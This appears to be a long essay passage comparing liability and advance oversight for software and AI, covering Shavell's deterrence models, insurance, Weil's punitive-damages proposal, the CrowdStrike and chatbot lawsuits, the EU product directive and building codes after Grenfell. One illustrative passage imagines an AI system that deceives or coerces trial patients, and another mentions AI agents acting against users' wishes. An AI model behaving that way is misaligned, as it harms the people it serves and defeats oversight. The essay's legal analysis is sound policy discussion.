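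People who lose a few days to illness have good reason not to sue if a lawsuit would cost them more than they could win, and they have no reason to count the benefit of making companies more careful. Shavell describes an extreme case in which a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it completely, but nobody takes the precaution because the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit and so nobody would sue. Software can easily do harm that is too small for each victim to sue over. A data leak that costs a million people $50 each does $50 million of harm, but no individual would hire a lawyer over $50. Class actions, which combine many people's claims in one lawsuit, can help. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would allow them against frontier AI developers and stop those developers from forcing victims into private arbitration.

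The figures from hospitals and kitchens apply less to a disaster. If a faulty program shut down a city's hospitals, many victims would have losses worth suing over, and the cause might be easier to find. Buzby and Frenzen thought that legal incentives were slightly stronger for outbreaks than for isolated illnesses. Small, scattered harms are therefore the most likely to escape lawsuits, and companies are least likely to have enough assets to pay for very large ones. Liability should work best between these extremes, especially against rich companies such as Google, which could easily pay $1 billion.

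### Raising damages, assets and insurance

Supporters of liability have proposed several remedies. One is for courts to make the companies that are held liable pay more than the harm they did, to make up for those that escape lawsuits. Shavell shows that damages restore the right incentive when they equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. In the software example, if a company has an even chance of escaping, damages should be $2 billion instead of $1 billion. A company with $2 billion in assets would then save the full $15 million by testing. But the company with $400 million would still save only $3 million, because it already stood to lose everything it had. If companies had to pay only as often as negligently injured patients in New York filed claims, damages would have to be about 65 times the harm.

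A government could instead ban companies from a risky activity unless they have enough assets. In the software example, if lawsuits were certain, any company with at least $667 million would choose to test. But if companies had an even chance of avoiding a lawsuit, no asset requirement would be enough to make them test. Asset requirements also shut out small companies that ought to operate. Shavell (1986) imagined a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but had an expected damage of only $100,000. A rule demanding $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily cover the expected damage and would have run the plant fairly safely. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) proved that the best asset requirement in his model is always lower than the full harm.

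Compulsory insurance can keep smaller companies in the market. Suppose the company with $400 million must buy $1 billion of coverage, and victims are certain to sue. An insurer that sets the premium at its expected payout would charge $20 million without the testing and $5 million with it. Spending $10 million on testing saves the company $15 million on its premium, so it tests. If it only wanted to minimize costs, it would not buy this coverage voluntarily, since 60 percent of the payout would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

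Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the company has no financial reason to test. Without insurance, the company would have spent up to $6 million on testing to protect its own assets. In Shavell's example, a utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might stop paying for extra inspections or better training if its insurer could not tell the difference. Insurers find it easier to check that a safety device is in place than to monitor how people behave.

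A software insurer could ask for test records, but it would need to know whether the developer had reported the results honestly and whether the tests were any good. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits able to rule out serious deception by an AI company were not yet feasible. Until such audits are feasible, compulsory insurance might make some developers less careful.

Insurance also does nothing about victims who don't sue. If the company had an even chance of escaping liability, testing would cut its premium by only $7.5 million. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the legal scholars Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs of their risks unless the companies are liable for the harm.

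Heavier liability may also hurt potential victims. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability for AI could leave them worse off if it greatly raised their cost of insuring against injury, because the extra safety might not be worth that much to them.

Asset and insurance requirements both apply before any harm occurs. If nobody may release a product without insurance, an insurer that refuses coverage has much the same power as an agency that refuses a license. A government that uses these requirements to strengthen liability still relies on advance oversight, but it leaves some of the decisions to insurers, who lose money if they misjudge the risk.

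Governments can also make a parent company or shareholders liable for harm a company causes, or prosecute the people responsible. Prison can deter someone who has no money to lose. But Shavell points out that criminal punishment is costly for society, and that parent companies and shareholders can reduce the risk only if they have their own assets at stake and some control over what the company does.

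### Harms too large to insure

Insurers can run out of money too. In an essay for Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company has no financial reason to guard against even greater harm.

Suppose an AI system could do $1 trillion of harm, and $10 million of testing would cut the chance of that harm from 0.02 percent to 0.005 percent. The testing would prevent $150 million of expected harm. But if the developer's own assets and the most insurance it can buy come to $1 billion, testing would reduce what it and its insurer together expect to pay by only $150,000. Even if they could pay $2 billion, the reduction would be only $300,000, far less than the testing costs.

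Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. If so, ordinary damages do little to address the main problem. Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

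In Weil's example, a developer deploys an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and they suffer harm and sue. The developer was lucky that the system revealed its willingness to deceive people in such a limited way. A court would make the developer pay for the patients' injuries, and also for the risk it took that the system would do something much worse. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for the punitive damages due to each plaintiff:

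S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that could never be compensated. C_P is the plaintiff's harm, and C_T is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. E_P measures how closely reducing the plaintiff's injury goes together with reducing the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of this measure for all such injuries. The measure is 1 if precautions that halve an injury also halve the risk of catastrophe.

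In the trillion-dollar example, N is $200 million without the testing and $50 million with it. If the developer had not tested, a patient who suffered a tenth of the total expected harm would receive $20 million in punitive damages, assuming the injury was of average relevance to the catastrophe. All the patients together would receive $200 million. Testing would reduce that total by $150 million, so the developer would be willing to spend $10 million on it.

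The calculation depends on knowing N. Shavell sees an advantage in liability because courts set damages after the harm, when they can see how large it was. A tax on pollution, by contrast, requires a forecast of the damage. Weil's punitive damages also require a forecast, of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil suggests that outside experts estimate N by testing what an AI system can do and how likely it would be to do it. Juries would then choose a figure that a reasonable person could have reached at the time of training or release. A regulator with a good enough estimate could use it to stop a dangerous release before any patient was hurt. Weil's proposal therefore gives up part of liability's advantage in information, though it still lets developers decide how to reduce the risk.

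Punitive damages can also exceed what a company can pay. Weil considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at an illustrative $10 million, the expected loss from that risk alone is $80 billion. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. But Shavell notes that American law sometimes forbids insurance against punitive damages. Where it does, the required insurance could not cover those damages.

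A more serious problem is that a dangerous system may cause no smaller harm before it causes a catastrophe. Suppose the system in the trillion-dollar example has only a one-in-50 chance of causing an injury that leads to a lawsuit, and testing does not change this chance. Punitive damages would have to be 50 times as large to have the same expected cost, which means $10 billion without the testing and $2.5 billion with it. A developer that can pay only $1 billion would go bankrupt in either case, so it would have no reason to test.

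Weil accepts in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that liability could give developers a strong incentive to prevent the injuries that warn of a catastrophe without making their systems safer. The paper's formula therefore sets higher damages for injuries that are closely tied to the catastrophic risk. Developers would then gain less by preventing only the visible injuries, but juries would have to estimate how close the tie is.

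Weil disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, the risk that developers impose on others. But Weil also says in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability cannot deal with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to come with a warning. It also does not work well against election interference, governments' own use of AI, or foreign developers with few assets in the country where the harm occurs.

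Oversight before release can work even if no smaller accident has happened first and the developer could not pay damages. But the regulator must be able to recognize the danger and write a rule that reduces it, which may be hardest for a new kind of system that has not yet harmed anyone.

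## What software makers are liable for today

In Shavell's models, a company pays for the harm it has done if someone sues and the company has the money. Under American law, software makers often don't have to pay even when both conditions are met. European law is about to become stricter, but mainly for injuries to individuals.

### Barriers in American courts

The contract is usually the first obstacle for a customer seeking damages. Software makers commonly disclaim warranties, which are promises about how well a product works, and cap damages at what the customer paid. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company's bid came out $1.95 million too low after it used a program with a bug. The maker had already corrected the bug for some other customers. The Washington Supreme Court still held the company to the terms that came with the program, which limited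 damages to the program's price. Such caps matter most for financial harm, because under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, courts presume that a cap is unfair if it covers physical injury from consumer goods.

A customer can try to get around the contract by suing in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and similar wrongs. Many of these suits are blocked by the economic loss rule, which generally prevents people from recovering in tort if they have lost only money, with no injury and no damage to other property. Software failures often cost money without injuring anyone. The rule makes sense between businesses that can bargain over who bears a risk, but many courts also apply it to strangers, who had no chance to bargain.

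Sellers face strict liability for some defective products, so someone physically injured by software may have to show that it is a product. The American Law Institute's influential summary of the law defines a product mainly as "tangible personal property", which fits a car better than a program. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers fell gravely ill. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product, and later courts have disagreed about whether it is. If software is not a product, the victim can still sue for negligence but must prove that the maker was careless.

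Courts usually won't hear a claim of computer malpractice either. Knight and Leveson explain in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that malpractice means failing to meet the standards of one's profession, and courts do not regard programmers as members of a profession in this sense because they need no license. Sharma notes that the legal scholar Bryan Choi has raised the possibility of changing this. Without a malpractice claim, which in many states lets clients recover purely financial losses from a negligent lawyer or accountant, software customers have a harder time escaping the economic loss rule.

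Knight and Leveson, who led a task force on licensing for the computing society ACM, did not think malpractice suits would be a clear improvement. Lawyers, insurers and jurors would decide whether an engineer had met the standard, and insurers would then reward engineers for following practices that had been successfully defended in court, even if other practices were safer.

Online services can also defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it has defeated many suits over what people post on social networks. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the answers.

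The victim must also prove that the software caused the harm, which is difficult when another person's decision came in between. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replies that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Victims of identity theft have a similar problem, since they can rarely show which company's leak gave the thief their data.

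### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon program. The update crashed more than eight million Windows machines, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and canceled 7,000 flights, and it put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's president said publicly that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

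Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. It alleged that CrowdStrike had hardly tested the update, had not released it in stages, and had installed it on Delta's computers even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates. CrowdStrike relied on the two companies' contract of June 2022, which limits each side's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike also argued that the economic loss rule prevented Delta from recovering its financial losses in tort, according to NBC Philadelphia.

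Delta withdrew its product liability claim before the judge ruled, so the court did not decide whether Falcon is a product. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected the claim that CrowdStrike had committed fraud before the contract began. She also found Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule unpersuasive, writing that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it. But she let Delta pursue claims for computer trespass and for gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness.

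Gross negligence matters because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse it. CrowdStrike's lawyer still expects the contract to cap any award in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2 percent of the losses Delta alleges. The judge decided only that Delta's claims might succeed, so Delta must still prove them. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame much of the damage on Delta's aging systems and say it refused help. American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five. Delta and CrowdStrike were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter that ended in April 2026.

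The stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so no cap applied to them. They sued for negligence and public nuisance, but the US District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025) dismissed their case. It ruled that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that limits states' power over airline prices, routes and services, overrode their claims, even though CrowdStrike is a software company (Bloomberg Tax, *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*, 2025). In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in a one-word ruling. The passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, Chiem reported in June (*Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*, 2026).

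CrowdStrike's reports and *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note from its annual accounts, show that the outage and related matters had cost it about $196 million after insurance by the end of April 2026. That is less than half of what Delta alone says it lost. CrowdStrike expects more legal and professional fees. It describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial, and its insurers will cover them entirely. Courts dismissed the shareholders' lawsuits. The outage gave CrowdStrike a reason to test updates better, even though it did not have to pay most of the victims' losses.

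Delta's difficulties are weaker evidence of a gap in the law than the passengers' difficulties. An airline can negotiate a contract, and a supplier that accepted unlimited liability would probably have charged more. Delta also kept using Falcon after the outage. The passengers had not chosen CrowdStrike or agreed to any limit on damages, but they received nothing from it in court.

### Chatbots and physical harm

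Lawsuits over deaths blamed on chatbots have had more success in getting past the early stages. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that his long and intimate conversations with the chatbots had led to his death. In 2025 a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss her negligence and product liability claims, according to a summary of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* by SoftwareSeni, a software company. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech.

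That ruling gets around one of the main obstacles to software suits, but it is an early-stage decision by one trial court, and other courts need not follow it. In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. No jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects lengthy litigation over the questions that remain.

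Section 230 has given chatbot companies little help so far. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported in June that courts had rejected it as a defense for chatbots. The ruling on Character.AI's motion to dismiss Garcia's case did not settle whether Section 230 applies, because the company did not raise it in that motion.

Character.AI has since become an example of Shavell's other problem, the defendant that cannot pay. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023. In October 2026 it entered bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy generally halts lawsuits against a company and makes victims share the remaining assets with its other creditors. Anyone with a new claim would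 therefore want a second, richer defendant, as Garcia had in Google.

On October 14, 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, adding to a dozen earlier ones in California, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One of the four concerns the death of a 15-year-old. A court is already handling many of the earlier cases together, so each family spends less on proving how the same product works.

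In another California case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practicing medicine without a license. If courts accept that theory, they would use a rule made for doctors to help decide what a software company owes.

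Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida sued in June. The eight mainly accuse the company of claiming, without good grounds, that its products were safe. They cite violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and delusions, as well as AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

An attorney general can sue a company over false promises without waiting for victims to hire lawyers, and no user agreement limits what the state can seek. But the company can comply either by making the product safer or by promising less.

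Legislators could settle some of the open questions. California already bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, let victims sue in federal court over defective design or missing warnings, and restrict contract terms that waive those rights. The Senate's draft AI bill would override state AI laws, and its effect on victims would depend partly on which state lawsuits survived.

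### Europe's new product law

The European Union has answered by statute some questions that American judges are deciding case by case. Its revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes inside a device or runs over the internet. Free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business is exempt. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, which matters because so many programs share components.

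A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not prove that the maker was careless. The directive makes the proof easier in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.
- It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, or malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use.
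- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or its causal role is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability, and it remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. But it can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defense may be important for frontier AI, because even experts cannot fully predict what a new model will do. Member states may restrict the defense in some circumstances.

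The directive covers a limited range of harm:

| Harm from defective software | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a family's home | Yes |
| Loss of personal photographs | Yes, if it causes a financial loss |
| A traveler's hotel bill after a canceled flight | No, if the loss is purely financial |
| An airline's lost revenue | No, because only individuals can claim |
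| A privacy violation or discrimination | Not by itself |

This law fits a case like Garcia's well, but not the CrowdStrike outage. Delta could not have claimed at all, and the passengers could not have claimed for new tickets or hotel rooms, though anyone injured might have had a case. Europe has settled that software is a product, but it has kept something close to the economic loss rule, so victims of purely financial harm must still rely on contracts or other national laws.

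A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sued under national negligence laws, which can cover some harms that the product directive leaves out. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the rules for those suits still differ from country to country.

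### What insurers will cover

Insurance can pay claims that a company cannot, but some insurers are trying to limit the AI risks they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can add them to ordinary businesses' general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission for their own AI exclusions. Berkley's wording was among the broadest, excluding claims from nearly any use of AI. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions.

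Other insurers sell coverage designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it, so it can charge careless companies more. This kind of policy is closer to what Shavell's theory requires than a general policy that covers AI only because the insurer didn't think to exclude it.

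The largest developers may need more coverage than they can buy. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would not cover the loss Delta alleges from one faulty update.

Victims' own insurance does not always cover their remaining losses. United Airlines is in a dispute with a cyber insurer over the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. If the insurer is right, other companies paid some of the victims' costs without a public judgment, and court records understate how much victims recover.

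### Does liability fail, or has nobody tried it?

Advocates of oversight read these gaps as evidence that courts cannot hold software makers accountable. Sharma observes that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, and that AI makes it harder to establish harm and the right to sue. Those who favor liability, such as Weil, can reply that American law has never subjected software makers to full liability. The behavior of a company that can cap its damages by contract and avoid product liability is weak evidence of how a company without those protections would behave.

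The reply is persuasive about some of the obstacles. Lawmakers can classify software as a product, make damage caps unenforceable and require companies to disclose evidence. The EU has done all three without requiring approval for each program. These failures of American law are a reason to reform liability before concluding that it does not work.

Few victims of food poisoning or medical negligence sue, even though food is plainly a product under liability law and courts recognize medical malpractice. If software followed the same pattern, removing every special protection for software makers would still leave many victims uncompensated.

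Harm might be easier to trace to software than to food. A chatbot can leave a full record of what it wrote, and investigators can trace a crash to a particular update, while someone with salmonella may never learn which meal caused it. Good records make it easier to find the maker and show what the program did. They are less useful for showing why a person acted on a chatbot's words, and they don't help anyone collect damages from a bankrupt company.

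The law today therefore supports the third premise, that liability deters too little, in the case of software. Reform might strengthen deterrence, but it would not necessarily remove the need for rules made in advance, since the European directive uses breaches of safety regulations as evidence of a defect.

Europe's experience should eventually provide better evidence, but not soon. The directive leaves older products under the previous law, and the Commission's first review is due by December 2030. Comparing Europe with the United States will also be difficult, because companies often sell the same program in both. If the directive leads them to make that program safer, Americans will benefit too, so the law could work without creating a difference in injury rates.

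## Building codes, permits and the engineer's stamp

Advocates of advance oversight for software rely on its record in other industries, and construction has one of the longest records. Several people must approve a new building before anyone may live in it, and each of them can stop the project.

### How a building gets permission

Suppose a developer wants to put up a six-story apartment building in an American city. The rules for it began as a model code. Private experts, including suppliers, builders and architects, write these codes, and governments give them legal force by adopting them (Landwehr, 2015, *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda*). Most American states and cities start from the International Building Code of the International Code Council, an association of building officials and other specialists. A city can change the rules when it adopts them. The rules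 also vary with a building's use, so the apartment building must meet some requirements that a single-family house need not.

The developer hires an architect and a structural engineer, who draw the plans and seal them. The city's building office will not consider plans for a building like this without both seals, which gives the two professionals some power over their client. Warden points out that software engineers lack this power, because an executive who wants to ship dangerous code can overrule an engineer or hire another one. A developer can also replace a structural engineer, but the new engineer must be licensed and personally seal the drawings. A seal alone would do less for software, because most programs don't need an office's approval before they run.

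A plans examiner compares the drawings with the code and sends them back until they comply. The office issues a permit only after that, and building without one is illegal.

Inspections follow the order of construction, because each stage hides the one before. An inspector looks at the steel bars before the crew pours concrete over them, and at the wiring and pipes before anyone closes the walls. Under the International Building Code, the builder may not continue past any of these points without the inspector's approval. For some critical work, such as structural welding, the owner must also pay for a specialist inspector. Nobody may move in until the office has done a final inspection and issued a certificate of occupancy.

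| Step | Who can stop the project | How |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the code | State legislature or city council | Prohibits a material or type of design |
| Sealed drawings | Architect or engineer | Refuses to seal them |
| Plan review and permit | Building office | Withholds the permit |
| Staged inspections | Inspector or building office | Rejects a stage, or orders all work to stop |
| Certificate of occupancy | Building office | Keeps the building empty |

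These powers work partly because delay is expensive. A developer paying interest on a construction loan will usually fix a fault rather than spend a month arguing about it. But delays also cost careful developers money. In Communications of the ACM, Landwehr concedes that builders sometimes have to wait for an inspector, ask for waivers from rules that don't fit, or use old technology because the code requires it. Even so, he writes, architects and builders say the code simplifies their work because everyone starts from the same rules.

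### Rules that followed disasters

Cities adopted early building codes largely to prevent fires that spread between buildings and burned whole districts. Such fires harm neighbors who had no say in how the first building was constructed.

California's licensing of civil engineers also followed a disaster. On March 12, 1928, the St. Francis Dam north of Los Angeles collapsed, killing around 400 people. William Mulholland, the city's chief water engineer, had inspected a leak there that day and judged the dam safe. State law did not require outside review of dams that cities built for themselves. In 1929 California began licensing civil engineers and put large dams, including those owned by cities, under state supervision.

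A license would probably not have prevented the collapse of the St. Francis Dam. Mulholland had no engineering degree, but he had built the Los Angeles Aqueduct and was one of the best-known engineers in the country, so a licensing board would very likely have accepted him. Later investigators found that one side of the dam rested on an ancient landslide, which geologists of the 1920s might not have recognized. Outside review had a better chance of helping, because Mulholland had raised the dam without widening its base to match, and another engineer might have objected. A disaster can lead to a rule that would not have prevented it, so evidence that a rule works has to come from what happens after its adoption.

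### What Florida's statewide code achieved

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, destroying 25,000 homes, damaging about 100,000 more and putting 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The damage showed that builders had used inadequate methods for decades despite local building codes. The state replaced those codes with a single statewide code and required licensed inspectors, as the International Code Council's *The Florida Building Code Story* recounts.

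Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance payments for wind damage to estimate that Florida's 2001 statewide code reduced losses by up to 72 percent. They also found that each dollar the code added to construction costs prevented six dollars of losses, and that the savings covered the added cost after about eight years.

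Any such study has to separate the effect of the code from the effect of age, because a house built under the new rules also has a newer roof. The 72 percent figure is at the upper end of the estimates. But even if the true savings were only a third of those in the benefit-cost analysis, the code would still save twice what it cost.

In *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017) found that wind losses in Florida were lower where local governments were rated better at enforcing their building codes, though the statewide code itself made the larger difference. The International Code Council puts the additional reduction in losses from good administration and enforcement at 15 to 25 percent. It also cites an estimate by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, that Florida avoids more than $1 billion of losses a year across a million structures.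 The council publishes model codes, so it has an interest in favorable figures.

Florida's experience is good evidence that a building code can be worth its cost. The homeowners themselves stood to gain from stronger houses, yet builders had not supplied them. One likely reason is the lemons problem, since buyers can't easily see how a roof is fastened. But Florida already had codes and building offices to improve, while most software has neither. Hurricanes also hit many similar houses at once, and insurers record the damage, which makes it easier to tell whether the rules work.

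### How the checks failed at Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire in Grenfell Tower, a 24-story public housing block in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the 1970s tower with panels that contained polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. England had building regulations, product tests, certificates and inspectors, but the public Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in its final report, published in September 2024, that nearly all of them had failed.

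The failures began with the product tests. The Inquiry found that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how dangerous they were in the form the builders used. Celotex, which made most of the insulation behind the panels, had added fire-resisting boards to a test wall at critical points so that it would pass. The Inquiry also found that the laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, was complicit. Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, kept relying on a 2005 test after changing the product.

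The British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, then issued misleading certificates that made Arconic's and Kingspan's products look safe to people who had not seen the tests. The Inquiry concluded that the board had failed to manage a conflict between attracting paying customers and investigating their products rigorously. The architects failed to recognize that the panels were dangerous, and the fire engineers never completed their fire safety strategy. The local council's building control office failed to check the design properly and issued a completion certificate.

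The national government was responsible for the official guidance on meeting the regulations. In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in a test it had commissioned. The government did not publish the results or tighten the guidance. The Inquiry also found that the government had divided responsibility for construction among too many departments and other bodies.

Many people checked the refurbishment, but several of them relied on the same misleading information about the products. An extra reviewer adds little protection if everyone is reading the manufacturer's account of its own test. Anderson saw a similar weakness in security evaluation, where vendors choose and pay the laboratories. Auditors of AI companies could have the same problem if they depend on the companies for both their fees and their information.

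Grenfell is weaker evidence against the engineer's stamp, because England did not have one. English law restricts who can use the title of architect, but people without the title can design buildings, and no licensed engineer had to seal the plans. The Inquiry recommended moving closer to the American system. Principal contractors, the firms in charge of construction, would need a license to work on higher-risk buildings, which are mainly tall residential ones. A director or senior manager would also have to personally promise to take all reasonable care to make the building safe. The Inquiry also recommended that the law protect the profession of fire engineer and that a single construction regulator take over many tasks, including testing and certifying products.

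Parliament acted before the final report. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the developer of a tall residential building in England needs approval from a new Building Safety Regulator before construction starts and again before anyone moves in. In 2025 many applications took far longer than the 12-week target for new buildings, which delayed badly needed housing.

In February 2025 the government accepted 49 of the Inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle, according to the law firm BCLP's *Government Response to Grenfell Phase 2 Report* (2025). It agreed to license principal contractors (Morby, *Government to license principal contractors after Grenfell*). But the roofing trade body NFRC (2026) reports that it refused to let the single regulator test and certify products, because of possible conflicts of interest. A regulator that had certified a product might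 be reluctant to admit later that the product was dangerous. The single regulator will instead oversee the organizations that test and certify products (BCLP, *The Single Construction Regulator*). Those organizations will still need paying customers, so the commercial pressure that the Inquiry criticized will continue, though under closer supervision.

Most of this reform has yet to happen. The Building Safety Regulator became a separate body in January 2026, and the UK government plans for the single regulator to start work in 2028 or 2029. The government confirmed its plans in July 2026 but gave few details of how the regulator would achieve its aims, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *The Single Construction Regulator* (2026). In October 2026 the government also introduced a bill to speed up the removal of flammable cladding from other buildings, with criminal penalties for people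 who obstruct repairs, as Law360 reported in *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*.

Punishment for the Grenfell fire has been slow too. Police sent prosecutors files on 54 individuals and 20 organizations, including the housing ministry and the local council, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* reports that prosecutors were still weighing charges in October 2026, after a nine-year investigation, and that lawyers expected the complex chains of responsibility to make the cases difficult.

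### A building code for software

Landwehr compares cybersecurity workers to firefighters in a medieval town where builders keep putting up new firetraps. His example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 after more than two years in a program that many websites used for encryption. The program did not check how much of its memory it was sending in reply to a request, so an attacker could read passwords and secret keys. Landwehr argues that most flaws that attackers use are mistakes in writing a program rather than in designing it, and that automated checks can find many of these mistakes.

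He wanted software experts and companies to agree on a code without waiting for legislation, perhaps with the support of insurers. Governments could adopt it later. In November 2014 forty people, including device developers, researchers and officials, met in New Orleans for two days to draft a code for medical device software.

The draft's preferred rule is to use a programming language that makes memory errors like Heartbleed impossible. Developers who choose another language can restrict themselves to its safer features, add automatic protection against memory errors, or follow a secure coding standard. Landwehr notes that none of these gives as much assurance. Each rule comes with a description of the flaws it addresses, what a developer needs to comply, and what an outside evaluator needs to check compliance.

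Another rule, from aviation, requires the developer's tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a drug pump must stop if there is air in the line or the reservoir is empty. The developer needs three tests: one with neither problem, one with only air in the line, and one with only an empty reservoir. If the programmer forgot to check for an empty reservoir, the last test will reveal it.

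The draft did not settle how it would be enforced. A regulator would still have to decide who judges whether a device complies, what to do about older devices and other companies' components, and how to update the rules. The group had no plans to maintain the rules itself. The draft also omitted evidence that each rule worked, partly because the evidence people submitted varied so much. Landwehr observes that codes for physical buildings usually omit such evidence too and rely on agreement among experts. Landwehr and Valdes (2017) report on a second workshop that did similar work for power system software.

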